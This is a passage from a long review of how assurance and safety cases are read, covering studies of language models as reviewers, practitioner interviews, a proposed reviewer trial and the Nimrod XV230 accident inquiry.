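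Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, used ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for claims from a project report and compared their lists. The overlap allowed a capture-recapture estimate like the one for Greenwell's readers. The estimated total was about 70 defeaters based on the full list of about 40, and about 30 based on the top 20. Bloomfield says the numbers are not meaningful. The models learned from much of the same text, so their lists probably overlap more than those of two independent readers, which would make the estimates too low. The models also missed the defeater Bloomfield considered key, although they found the general class it belonged to.

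### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues used models to carry out the review itself. They turned each of the first four steps of the GSN standard's staged procedure into a set of instructions. For each problem, the model had to name the element of the argument, describe what was wrong and suggest a repair, all in a fixed format. They left out the audit of the evidence, so the models did not read any test reports.

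They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases:

- a component of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts where other road users will go (38 elements);
- a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief (27 elements);
- an instant messaging server (24 elements);
- a system that keeps a car in its lane (76 elements).

The researchers gave each model three versions of the instructions: a plain request, a request with step-by-step rules, and the same rules with a worked example from a fifth case. They covered four steps of the procedure and repeated everything five times, for a total of 960 reviews. One researcher scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on *informativeness* (how concrete the model's explanations were), *coherence* (how free the review was from invented or nonsensical statements), and *usefulness* (how much it would help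 somebody working on the case).

This table averages their published scores over the four steps, for the instructions with a worked example:

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Every model was better at explaining its comments than at making useful ones. The reviews were vaguer with the plain request, and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 for usefulness, near the bottom of the scale.

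The pump's published diagram uses the label G3 for two different claims. The claim that the pump guards against giving too much of the drug has no support, while the one about giving too little does. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the claim about too much had no evidence. Gemini reported that neither claim had any, apparently because they shared a label. GPT-4.1 listed all five labels that the diagram used more than once, but in general the models reliably found only about half of the repeated labels. They also overlooked some unfinished claims, even in a case where these were marked as unfinished.

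Some comments were wrong because the cases referred to documents that Yu and colleagues didn't have and so couldn't give the models, a problem any outside reviewer would recognise. The models flagged these references as faults, which doesn't help a developer who has the documents.

Other challenges were too general to act on. DeepSeek-R1 objected that the operational testing logs in the Baidu case might not support the claims above them if the logs did not cover both design and operation comprehensively. This is true of any logs. A reviewer with access to them could check whether they cover both, and would have a fault to report only if they did not.

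#### Whether the scores measure faults found

Yu and colleagues had no list of the faults in the four cases, so they could not work out what share a model found or how many of its criticisms were mistaken. A review that explains three trivial problems clearly can score well on informativeness and still miss a hazard. The researchers did know about the repeated labels and the unsupported claims, and counting how many each model caught would have given them a limited but useful measure of fault-finding.

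Nobody reviewed the same cases by hand for comparison. Two researchers agreed on scoring rules using a sample, but only one scored the full set, and the Cohen's kappa results suggest that a second scorer could have produced noticeably different scores. When the models rated the four cases, their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual cases was about what chance would produce.

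The largest case in the experiment had 76 elements, all laid out explicitly, whereas the air traffic control case mentioned earlier ran to more than 500 pages, so the experiment has little bearing on industrial archaeology. Newer models have also replaced all four models in the experiment, and would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes. The 2026 studies don't show whether they do, because Rohlinger and colleagues reused defeaters from 2024 and the other relevant study that year analysed cases written by GPT-4o.

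### NASA researchers' objections, and the replies

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific evidence that these uses work. The two NASA researchers found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, eight of which described some test of whether the idea worked. They thought none had shown that it did.

Four studies tested a model on the notation, with questions such as whether one element can have several others beneath it. The answers are in public online manuals, so a correct answer proves little. Six checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. But those examples came from papers older than the models, which may have learned them during training, and most were small academic exercises that omit much of what real certification requires.

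Graydon and Lehman object more broadly that a language model produces text without regard for whether it is true, so a person has to supervise it. Supervising a machine's review is a different task from reviewing, and nobody has measured how well people do it. A reviewer given a long, plausible list of doubts may check those and never think of one that is missing. Graydon and Lehman also argue that if a model helps because it has absorbed common patterns of defeater, a printed checklist might help a person as much, at almost no cost. And if most of the effort in a safety argument goes into thinking, automating the writing won't save much.

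Bloomfield spoke at the same meeting and was more favourable. Bloomfield argued that people come to understand a system partly by struggling with its assurance case, so a tool that removes that struggle does harm, but a tool that relieves them of long documents and clerical work is welcome. Bloomfield also thought people could use a model for a second opinion, as they would a colleague, and expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it.

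This answers the point about typing better than the point about supervision. Bloomfield himself lists drawbacks, including reduced scrutiny, being swamped with suggestions, and a search for defeaters that is "somewhat addictive" and can displace thinking. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their talks suggest, and both want proper evaluation.

Language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so objections about what they can do need testing again on current ones. Supervising the models will remain a problem as they improve, and may get harder. Users stay alert when a model is wrong in one comment out of three, but if it is wrong in one out of two hundred, most will stop checking long before they reach the bad one.

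### Cases that a machine wrote

Language models can both write and review assurance cases. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) represented 46 human-written cases and 217 written by GPT-4o as networks of linked boxes, then trained several programs to tell the two kinds apart. The best program correctly classified 70 of 72 cases held out from training, with an F1 of 0.98.

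This is less impressive than it looks. Of the 72 test cases, 61 were machine-written, so a program that always answered "machine" would get an F1 of 0.92. Also, 39 of the 46 human cases were about drones and came from a single collection, with a layout that none of the machine-written cases used, so a program could have done very well by learning to recognise that collection.

Ikhwantri and Marijan also compared machine-written cases with human ones for the same systems, and concluded that GPT-4o reproduced the content more reliably than the structure. In one collection, its cases had counterparts for 99 per cent of the human elements, but the links between elements scored only 0.18 on F1. In another, the figures were 75 per cent and 0.50. The result for content is doubtful, because their published method pairs each human element with the best remaining machine element, however dissimilar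 the two are. The result for structure is also complicated, because the original collections had no links for the machine-written cases and the researchers asked GPT-4o to add them afterwards.

If the finding about structure is right, it should worry reviewers, because the links express the argument's reasoning. The GSN standard calls a case with sensible boxes but the wrong arrows a superficial argument. Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using their programs to pick out machine-written cases for closer human inspection, and they are clear that the programs don't judge whether an argument is good.

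### Which of the three difficulties a model could ease

#### Finding the argument

A model should be most valuable here, since it can read several hundred pages much faster than a person can. It could propose an argument, cite a page number for every claim, and list any claims it found no support for. None of these experiments tested a model on this task.

Bloomfield asked Gemini Pro to rewrite 285 claims from real safety cases as short logical statements, then turn them back into English. The result matched the original directly for 101 claims and kept its meaning for another 148. For the other 36, about one in eight of the total, the meaning changed or was partly lost. One claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". This experiment is the closest evidence on how well a model could rebuild a whole argument from a long narrative. That task is harder because the model must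 first find the claims, so the error rate could be higher, though a current model might well do better.

A model that has read about thousands of presses could easily assume that this press has a two-button control, as Ruth was tempted to, and include that in its account of the developer's argument. The page numbers are a partial safeguard, because Ruth can see at once that the claim about the buttons doesn't have one.

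#### Knowing less than the developer

Models have the broad general knowledge that Ruth lacks when she reviews an insulin pump. The doubt about birds suggests that even an old model could have told her that patients can react to a pump's materials. It could also explain an occlusion, so she wouldn't have to wait a week for the author's answer.

A model can't tell the reviewer about four complaints in the developer's files unless someone gives it the files. It might notice that the case cites no complaint records and advise her to ask for them, which would be useful. But the models in the experiment by Yu and colleagues flagged every kind of missing document, and a developer who has dismissed ten pointless requests may also dismiss a useful one.

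#### Comments about presentation

Some of the models' most useful comments were about flaws in the form of the argument, such as repeated labels and claims with no support beneath them. An author could run these checks before submitting the case, so that human reviewers get a tidier document and have more time. This seems the safest use of a model in the review process, because the errors are easy to check and missing one does little harm.

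Giving reviewers the same tool could make things worse. It will produce as many comments on wording as anyone wants, each with a clear explanation and a suggested fix, and a project that counts closed comments will look more diligent even if its reviews are worse.

### Whether good presentation is still a sign of quality

A confused, badly written safety case gives a reviewer some reason to suspect that the engineering was confused too. This inference was never very reliable, because many good engineers write badly. But writing a clear argument used to take work, and an author who had to explain in plain words why a cage makes a press safe would sometimes discover that it didn't. Bloomfield thinks this struggle, which also made the argument clear, is worth keeping.

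An author can now get clear prose from a model without struggling to write it. If many authors do, a well-written case will no longer be much evidence that anyone understood the system, although a badly written one might still be a bad sign. Reviewers would probably take a while to adjust. In one talk, Bloomfield calls the models persuasive and beguiling, and asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?"

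Polished writing could also help reviewers find more flaws, because it removes the obstacles that stop them at the early steps and lets them reach the reasoning sooner. A smooth sentence about the cage, for example, might make the missing plunger easier to spot because nothing else on the page needs attention. None of these studies tested whether polish helps reviewers more than it hinders them.

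In the meantime, reviewers can protect themselves by asking the author to explain a branch of the argument aloud, without notes, and by asking who or what wrote each part. Gohar and colleagues want defeater cards to record the background of contributors, "human or automated", and this would be just as useful for claims.

### A trial that would answer the main question

The main question is whether the three difficulties make reviewers miss faults that matter, and a trial could answer it if the experimenters knew the faults in advance. They would commission a new safety case that no model could have seen in training, have specialists correct it as well as they can, and then plant twelve faults. Three would be of each type:

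- *Visible in the argument*, such as a claim about all hazards with support for only some of them.
- *Visible only with knowledge of the field*, such as a braking system that waits for both wheels to touch the ground.
- *Visible only in the evidence*, such as a test report for an earlier version of the software.
- *Absent from the file*, such as a complaint that the developer will hand over only if a reviewer asks for it.

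The experimenters would then vary the length of the case (20 or 200 pages, with the same faults), the format of its argument (a diagram or ordinary prose), and the reviewers' knowledge. To vary knowledge, they would first give a randomly chosen half of the reviewers two days of teaching about the system and its field. This is better than comparing specialists with outsiders, because specialists may differ in other ways, such as being older or more stubborn.

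This makes eight combinations. With twelve reviewers in each, there would be 96 people, and every comparison would have 48 on each side. Suppose the share of faults that people find typically varies by about 20 percentage points from one reviewer to the next. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be:

1.96 × 20 × √(1/48 + 1/48) ≈ 8 percentage points

The trial would probably detect a difference of 12 points but would probably miss one of 5 points. It would need many more people to show, for example, that diagrams help with long cases but not with short ones.

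For each reviewer, the experimenters would record the planted faults found, the false alarms, the time spent and whether the reviewer would accept the case. They would also sort the comments into presentation and substance, without knowing which version each reviewer had read. If reviewers make fewer presentation comments when the argument is explicit, the standard's explanation is probably right. If they make just as many, they may simply be choosing easy comments, which the experimenters could check by giving some reviewers an extra day.

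A second round could introduce machines by comparing reviewers who work alone, with a checklist, or with a current model. A good fourth group would give each reviewer a role, such as tester or user, as software inspectors sometimes do, because this costs nothing. The model should also review the case by itself, but how a person and the model perform together matters more, since that is how people would use it. To test the effect of fluency, half the reviewers in each group would get a version of the case that a model had polished without changing the reasoning or the faults.

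Nobody has done this because it would be expensive. At ten minutes a page, the 48 people with the long version would spend about 1,600 hours just reading it in the first round, which is most of an engineer's working year. A 500-page case would take them 4,000 hours. The expense is small compared with the cost of developing an aircraft, but no single developer has much reason to pay for it.

Even with a bigger budget, experimenters can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and the faults that kill people are often ones that nobody thought of. Some of the twelve should therefore come from real systems where reviewers approved the case and the fault was discovered only in service.

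## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Asking reviewers of assurance cases about their work takes much less effort than running a trial with 96 of them. Researchers have done this only a few times, usually while studying something broader, such as whether assurance cases are worth having. One advantage of these general questions is that when someone complains about reading cases, the interviewer hasn't prompted the complaint.

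### Who the researchers asked

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people to an interview, and nine agreed. Two assessed systems for a US federal certifying agency. The others were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer and two university researchers. Between them they had worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft.

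The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered why people used assurance cases, how the cases helped and what made them difficult. Cheng and colleagues sorted the answers into themes, then asked the interviewees to rate each theme's importance from 1 to 5. The published averages for the benefits (3.86, 3.86, 3.71 and 3.14) are possible only if seven people gave ratings, so two of the nine interviewees apparently didn't.

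Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases about how they become confident that a case's claims are true. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had developed them, so at least 11 had done both. This overlap makes it hard to separate developers' opinions from reviewers', although people who have done both jobs are well placed to compare them.

For *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2023), Liberati, Martin and colleagues studied people new to the method. A programme called Safer Clinical Systems had asked teams in British hospitals to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the routes patients take through their care. One team covered the prescribing of medicines to patients who had just arrived on an acute ward. Nine hospital sites took part between 2011 and 2016. Most of the 143 interviews were with team members and programme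 leaders, but 15 were with executives and board members, the intended readers of the safety cases. Two of the researchers also analysed the 13 safety cases the teams submitted.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) is based mainly on documents. In early 2011, experts on six British industries each wrote a quick review of their industry's literature. Two other experts checked each review, and the results were discussed at a workshop. Kelly co-wrote the paper, so any agreement with the GSN standard is not independent confirmation.

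### Cases that are hard to read

Cheng and colleagues identified seven kinds of challenge, and navigating and understanding large assurance cases was rated highest. The interviewees had raised it themselves before anyone asked them to rate it. This is the best independent support in these studies for the claim that reviewers struggle to find the argument.

The interviewees were talking about large cases, especially graphical ones, and said that limited software for creating, maintaining and reviewing them was partly to blame. Their complaint differs somewhat from the one about industrial archaeology. Writing down a missing argument fixes that problem but may make a large diagram harder to follow, because every step adds another box.

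The two certifiers were fairly positive about diagrams. One said they were "really easy to understand from a high level", which doesn't rule out getting lost in the lower levels. Both found cases usually easier to review when the manufacturer had used a commercial tool. One of the safety analysts used GSN only in small amounts, with text and tables around each diagram to explain what it was supposed to justify.

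Length can't explain the problems in the hospital cases. Without summaries and appendices, they ran from 14 to 40 pages, with a median of 20. At ten minutes a page, the median case takes a little over three hours to read. With everything attached, the longest submission was 360 pages. Some cases were clear and precise, while others were disorganised and hard to follow.

The teams were much better at describing hazards than at arguing that they had controlled them. In the 11 cases with a usable count, the median number of hazards was 22. But Liberati and colleagues found no case with both an unambiguous safety claim and a strong argument for believing it. Some teams listed their activities in place of a claim. No team explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, although the programme had asked them to explain how they had achieved this.

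These safety cases contained little argument, so a reader could have spent a long time looking for it. One participant called the safety case "a really good repository for all the stuff we've done", but doubted that people used it to prove the pathway was safe. Sujan and colleagues describe the same habit in the car industry, where some companies use the safety case to store the documents that their safety process produces.

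The clinicians' inexperience was part of the reason. They had to learn how to analyse hazards, structure an argument and present evidence persuasively, and still found this difficult well into the programme's second phase. They also struggled to decide where a pathway began and ended.

Many of the hazards came from problems the teams had no power to fix, such as staffing levels, so an honest team couldn't have claimed that its pathway was safe. In one safety case, the team listed 99 ways the pathway could fail, judged its reliability unacceptably low, and called for a radical redesign. The document failed as a safety case, but readers probably learned more from it than they would have from a confident claim.

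### How people review a case

All 19 people whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed used review to gain confidence in assurance cases. This isn't surprising, since asking a colleague to read something requires no special training or software. The next most common methods were looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist.

"Review" can mean very different things, however. Five of the 19 practitioners described interrogating the argument step by step, as opposed to checking its spelling and notation. Among the studies, this is the closest finding to the standard's claim that reviewers' comments drift towards presentation, and it suggests that practitioners recognise the difference. The other 14 may also have interrogated arguments but not described it that way. The sample is also small, and even if it were random, five out of 19 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere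 from about a tenth to a half.

None of the seven challenges in Cheng and colleagues' study concerns reviewers who focus too much on presentation. If reviewers often sent back pages of comments about layout, one might expect the people who received them to complain. But this is weak evidence against the standard's claim. The interviewers asked about assurance cases in general, so interviewees might not have thought of reviewers' comments. The researchers also dropped any theme that another researcher couldn't identify reliably in the transcripts (a Cohen's kappa below 0.6), which could have excluded the complaint if two people had made it in different ways.

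#### Why few people want a number

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how confident someone should be in an assurance case. In a very simple one, the reviewer gives each lower claim a probability and multiplies them. Suppose Ruth is 95 per cent sure that the insulin pump's developers have controlled each of the three hazards in its log. If her doubts about the three are unrelated, she should be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, sure that they have controlled all of them. But her doubts may all come from one suspicion, such as that the engineer who did the three analyses was careless. In that case the three claims would be either all true or all false, and she should be 95 per cent sure that they are all true.

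The multiplication is easy, but Ruth has to judge how her doubts are related, and the 95 per cent was also her own judgement. The practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They gave several reasons for not using methods of assessing confidence more generally:

- the methods add work;
- the guidance on them is inadequate;
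- the results are subjective and hard to interpret;
- it isn't clear that the methods are trustworthy.

Most of these reasonable objections also apply to ordinary review. A colleague's opinion that an argument "seems fine" is at least as subjective as 86 per cent, and it gives the author less to question. Ruth's calculation at least shows that her answer depends on whether she suspects one engineer or has three separate worries. She could keep the list of worries without the number.

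### What reviewers know, and how many there are

One of the certifiers whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed described an assurance case as a way to present a design to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it". The certifier saw this lack of knowledge as a reason to have an assurance case, and thought a good case also made it easier to tell the manufacturer exactly what was wrong.

Sujan and colleagues are less optimistic, at least about civil aviation. They write that most safety cases there require a good understanding of how designers built the system and how people operate it, which a report alone can hardly provide. The two views may be compatible, because the certifier was describing a document that starts a conversation, while an understaffed regulator may have time only to read.

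Reviewers are in short supply, a difficulty the GSN standard doesn't mention. Sujan and colleagues describe regulators as already stretched and understaffed. Citing Leveson, they add that assessors find it hard to build expertise when arguments, evidence and acceptance criteria differ from case to case. Yu and colleagues also call manual review labour-intensive and say it requires considerable expertise. That requirement limits how quickly a regulator can fix the shortage by hiring.

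The difficulties vary by industry. These are the points in Sujan and colleagues' review that matter most to someone reading a case:

| Industry | Points that bear on review |
|---|---|
| Cars | Criteria for accepting a case are poorly defined. Some cases are bulky and repeat information from other documents. |
| Civil aviation | A report can't fully explain the system. Regulators may lack enough staff with the right knowledge. |
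| Defence | There are good and bad examples from long experience. Some cases became paper exercises that changed nothing. |
| Nuclear | The regulator publishes detailed principles for assessing cases, but still finds common shortcomings. |
| Oil, gas and chemicals | Reports often run to several hundred pages. A consultancy may write a standard one with little input from the operator. |
| Railways | The company that controlled the infrastructure reviewed and approved the train operators' cases. |

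In the railway arrangement, the reviewer already knew a lot about the system and would suffer if a train operator got something wrong. It also had a commercial relationship with the companies it reviewed, so it was less independent than a regulator.

Comparing the rows requires caution because different experts wrote the underlying reviews. One may have emphasised staffing simply because it was on his mind. An industry without a complaint in the table may still have the problem. The reviews also date from 2011, when the car industry was only beginning to use safety cases widely.

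Health regulators' decisions are better evidence of a shortage than opinions are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and responded partly by asking manufacturers for assurance cases. According to Sujan and colleagues, the FDA limited the requirement to these pumps because it didn't yet have the skills and experience to extend it. The body responsible for health software in England hired safety engineers from other industries to help set up its own requirement.

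#### Getting hold of the evidence

A reviewer who understands the system still has to check the evidence. In *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards*, Nair, De La Vara and colleagues (2015) surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries about how they handle evidence. They concluded that testing and similar checks play a major role in safety assurance, and that industry needs better tools for collecting and handling evidence. The need for better tools fits the complaints in the interviews, although it concerns the evidence more than the argument it supports.

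*Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with people at six European companies, chosen from the researchers' own contacts. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) summarises the results. Teams mostly produced security evidence in their own way, with no framework for the whole organisation. The problems were more organisational than technical, so better software may not be enough to solve them. A reviewer at such a company who wants to see a test record may first have to find out which team has it. The study covered security, where assurance cases are newer, so the companies' safety evidence may have been in better order.

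For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), researchers interviewed 18 experts on two software certification standards. Topics included whether different evaluators reach consistent results and what evidence evaluators can see, such as the source code. Even experienced evaluators learn less from a description of the code than from reading it.

### Readers who had to decide what to do

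The hospital executives and board members who received the safety cases were not regulators and could not grant or refuse a licence. Some welcomed the documents, and one thought a safety case would be easier to respond to than the other quality and safety data they received. Others couldn't see what a safety case added to the hospital's *risk register*, an existing list of risks and what the hospital is doing about them.

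The leaders' main difficulty was deciding what to do next. A safety case might describe a serious hazard that had not yet harmed anyone, while problems in other departments already had. One leader compared this to a council that waits for a death before it pays for a pedestrian crossing. Some leaders feared that boards, which have a legal duty to act on risks they know about, would spend money on whichever pathway happened to have a safety case. A single hospital could not fix some of the hazards, such as incompatible computer systems.

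The authors had partly hoped for this discomfort. Several teams used their safety cases to get senior managers' attention, and one told its board outright that its processes were unsafe. In a regulated industry the incentives are nearly the opposite, because a company that wants permission to operate has good reason to sound reassuring. A reviewer there has to look for bad news, whereas the hospital leaders received plenty and didn't know where to start.

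One leader said that a hospital could in theory write a safety case for each of hundreds of pathways, but that "if you write hundreds no one would ever read them". The number of cases would make review hard even if each one were short and clear. Reading 300 safety cases of 20 pages each, at ten minutes a page, would take 1,000 hours.

Authors and readers also differed in Cheng and colleagues' study. Both software developers valued assurance cases because writing one made them think more rigorously about safety, while the certifiers talked about communication. Several of the listed challenges, such as updating the case when the software changes, mainly affect authors. The published ratings don't separate the two groups, so a difficulty that mattered greatly to both certifiers could look unimportant in the average.

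### Volunteers describing their own work

These studies are better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how common each difficulty is. Cheng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and software safety events, and four out of five people they invited declined. Those who agreed were probably more interested in assurance cases than most engineers, and may have viewed them more favorably. Only two were certifiers. The 16 reviewers in Diemert and colleagues' sample are a better source on the work of reviewing, but they did not necessarily have the authority to reject a case.

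Evaluators may also be unusually hard to recruit for studies. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* reports that finding participants was much harder than in the same researchers' earlier studies of software engineering, and attributes this to the sensitive and political nature of certification. Regulators who regret an approval have little reason to discuss it with researchers.

People's accounts of their own reviewing are also unreliable. An engineer who believes he scrutinizes every argument may do so only for the first ten pages, and he may not realize it. Researchers would need timesheets and marked-up drafts to find out how long a review takes or how many of its comments concern wording, and these interviews include neither.

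The hospital researchers spent more than 850 hours observing clinical teams at work, but not the executives reading the results. Their notes describe a meeting where staff discussed changes they thought would be good to make and didn't write down the ones they knew would be impossible. The observer heard about those changes, but someone with only the written record would not have known to ask about them.

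## What accident inquiries found about safety case review

After an accident, investigators can compare what reviewers say they did with minutes, draft reports and other people's memories, which interviewers can rarely do. The best-known such inquiry concerned Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The defence secretary ordered it in December 2007, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) almost two years later. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary. Haddon-Cave later explained what he thought had gone wrong with military safety cases in general in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the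 Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

### The aircraft and its safety case

XV230 entered service in October 1969 as a maritime reconnaissance aircraft. According to the Review, its manufacturers introduced the dangerous parts of the design in three stages, about ten years apart:

- In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a hot air pipe that ran through a compartment low in the fuselage.
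- In about 1979, British Aerospace added a supplementary cooling pack, with its own hot duct.
- In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

The pipes could reach 400 degrees and ran through a compartment that also held fuel couplings. On 2 September 2006, shortly after XV230 had refuelled in the air, fuel touched the hot ducting and caught fire. The crew couldn't reach the compartment, which had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

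Nearby enemy forces cut short work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but he could only rank the possible sources of fuel by likelihood, with an overflow during refuelling first and a leaking coupling second. BAE Systems, which succeeded the manufacturers, said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*.

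The Nimrod's safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, had already given people a chance to notice the danger. Regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

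(In his speech, Haddon-Cave says that the ministry outsourced the case entirely to the manufacturers. His own Review contradicts this, and the difference matters, because the ministry's team made one of the worst mistakes itself.)

### How three organisations signed it off

By the end of its two phases of work, BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards had both labels, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work.

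BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. The Review concludes that BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the job was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave says in his speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

QinetiQ was there to protect the ministry against this. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. QinetiQ had also never clarified what its role as independent adviser involved. The ministry's team had failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser, a separate role, to audit the case.

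The ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Haddon-Cave found that this manager assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way and failed to alert his superiors when he realised he had overlooked important issues. The team accepted BAE's reports without reading them carefully, then graded the outstanding hazards itself, including H73, which it graded "Tolerable".

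Engineers usually grade a risk by severity and likelihood together, so they can accept a fire that would destroy an aircraft as tolerable if they think it unlikely enough. The leader of the ministry's team told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", Army Technology reports. He also said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

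According to the speech, the safety case had not properly closed off or mitigated 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. The Review's figure is for BAE's work at handover, when a reviewer could tell from H73's label that nobody had finished assessing the hazard. By the time the ministry's team had finished a year later, H73 was graded "Tolerable" and looked settled. A reviewer would then have needed some knowledge of the aircraft, or a look at the reasons for the grade, to doubt it.

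In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the cooling pack's duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. *The Nimrod Review* calls this a missed "wake up call". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, by a specialist who advised the British safety regulator on the lessons of the accident, notes that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

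### What a careful reader would have caught

If 40 per cent of the hazards in BAE's reports were open, a reviewer at QinetiQ who read five entries chosen at random would have had a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one open hazard (1 − 0.6⁵). With ten entries, the chance would have been over 99 per cent. Finding one would have given the reviewer a reason to ask how many others there were. This assumes that the labels marking hazards as open were easy to see. They probably were, since Haddon-Cave blames the ministry's team for not reading the reports carefully.

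We can therefore learn very little from the sign-off about the limits of careful manual review, because nobody carried one out. Better notation or a longer checklist wouldn't have helped a reviewer who didn't open the reports. BAE failed to disclose the open hazards, but the people this misled could have found the hazards in the reports, unlike a complaint hidden in a developer's private files.

In his summary, Haddon-Cave calls QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and doesn't blame its failure on the length of the reports. Still, a method that depends on people reading long, tedious documents is arguably a poor one, because people skip them. Haddon-Cave complains that authors pad safety cases to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor". The ministry was also under heavy pressure to save money. *The Nimrod Review* reports that an airworthiness team had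 warned in 1998 of low staffing, declining experience and "perceived overstretch generally".

Missing knowledge was a more ordinary difficulty in reviewing the Nimrod safety case. None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. It didn't address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment, even though the compartment contained both fuel and a very hot pipe. The Nimrod also had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which according to Haddon-Cave had caused no concern. If a reviewer had asked the people who maintained the aircraft, she might have learned about leaks, which he considers the second most likely source of the fuel. She might not have thought of an overflow during refuelling, but fuel from either source could reach the same pipe, so insulating or moving the pipe would have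 dealt with both.

Haddon-Cave wrote that what really mattered to BAE's chief airworthiness engineer was "producing an impressive-looking set of reports on time". Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This looks like the confirmation bias that Leveson worries about, and it makes a thick report seem sufficient to readers who already believe its conclusion. Human Factors 101 points out that anyone who judged only by past incidents could have called the Piper Alpha platform safe the day before it burned.

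A hidden argument explains much less of the failure, because H73 had its own number and a label showing that it was unfinished. A reader could see the problem without reconstructing any reasoning. The reviewers also made too few comments of any kind, and the summary doesn't mention any who spent too long on wording or layout.

### Twelve complaints about military safety cases

Haddon-Cave thought that the Nimrod case was part of a wider pattern, and listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases. They fall roughly into five groups:

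- The documents are too long, their language is obscure, and they give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
- Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write them, with too little help from the people who fly and maintain it.
- They cost far more than the risks they deal with would justify.
- Their authors aim to show compliance and to confirm that the aircraft is safe. If it is an old aircraft, they collect old design papers and ignore the effects of age.
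- Finished cases sit on shelves, and auditors check the process behind them more than the content.

Only the complaint about auditors directly concerns reviewers. The first group of complaints describes problems that would make any reviewer's work harder, much as the GSN standard describes. But consultants who had never seen the aircraft could also write a short, clear case that was wrong, and a reviewer who knew no more than they did would probably be satisfied with it.

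The British nuclear regulator reports similar problems from its own experience of assessing cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors that the main document often contains so much detail that the significant claims are hard to find. People may also review and approve the many documents in a large case one by one, then assume that the whole case is sound because each document was approved.

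In another of the regulator's examples, an author assumes early on, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart that a single fire wouldn't disable both. Later sections treat this as a fact. A specialist who reviews only a later section would have no reason to question it. The regulator also refers its inspectors to *The Nimrod Review* and reproduces that review's list of shortcomings, so the two sources aren't entirely independent. But the regulator's own list includes details from nuclear plants that couldn't have come from the review.

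### Authors who dig through old papers

Haddon-Cave's list also includes "archaeology", but he uses the word differently from the GSN standard. In the standard, it means a reviewer digging for an argument that the author failed to set out. Haddon-Cave uses it for authors who have to write a safety case for an aircraft designed decades earlier, so they search the archives for old design and compliance documents and compile what they find.

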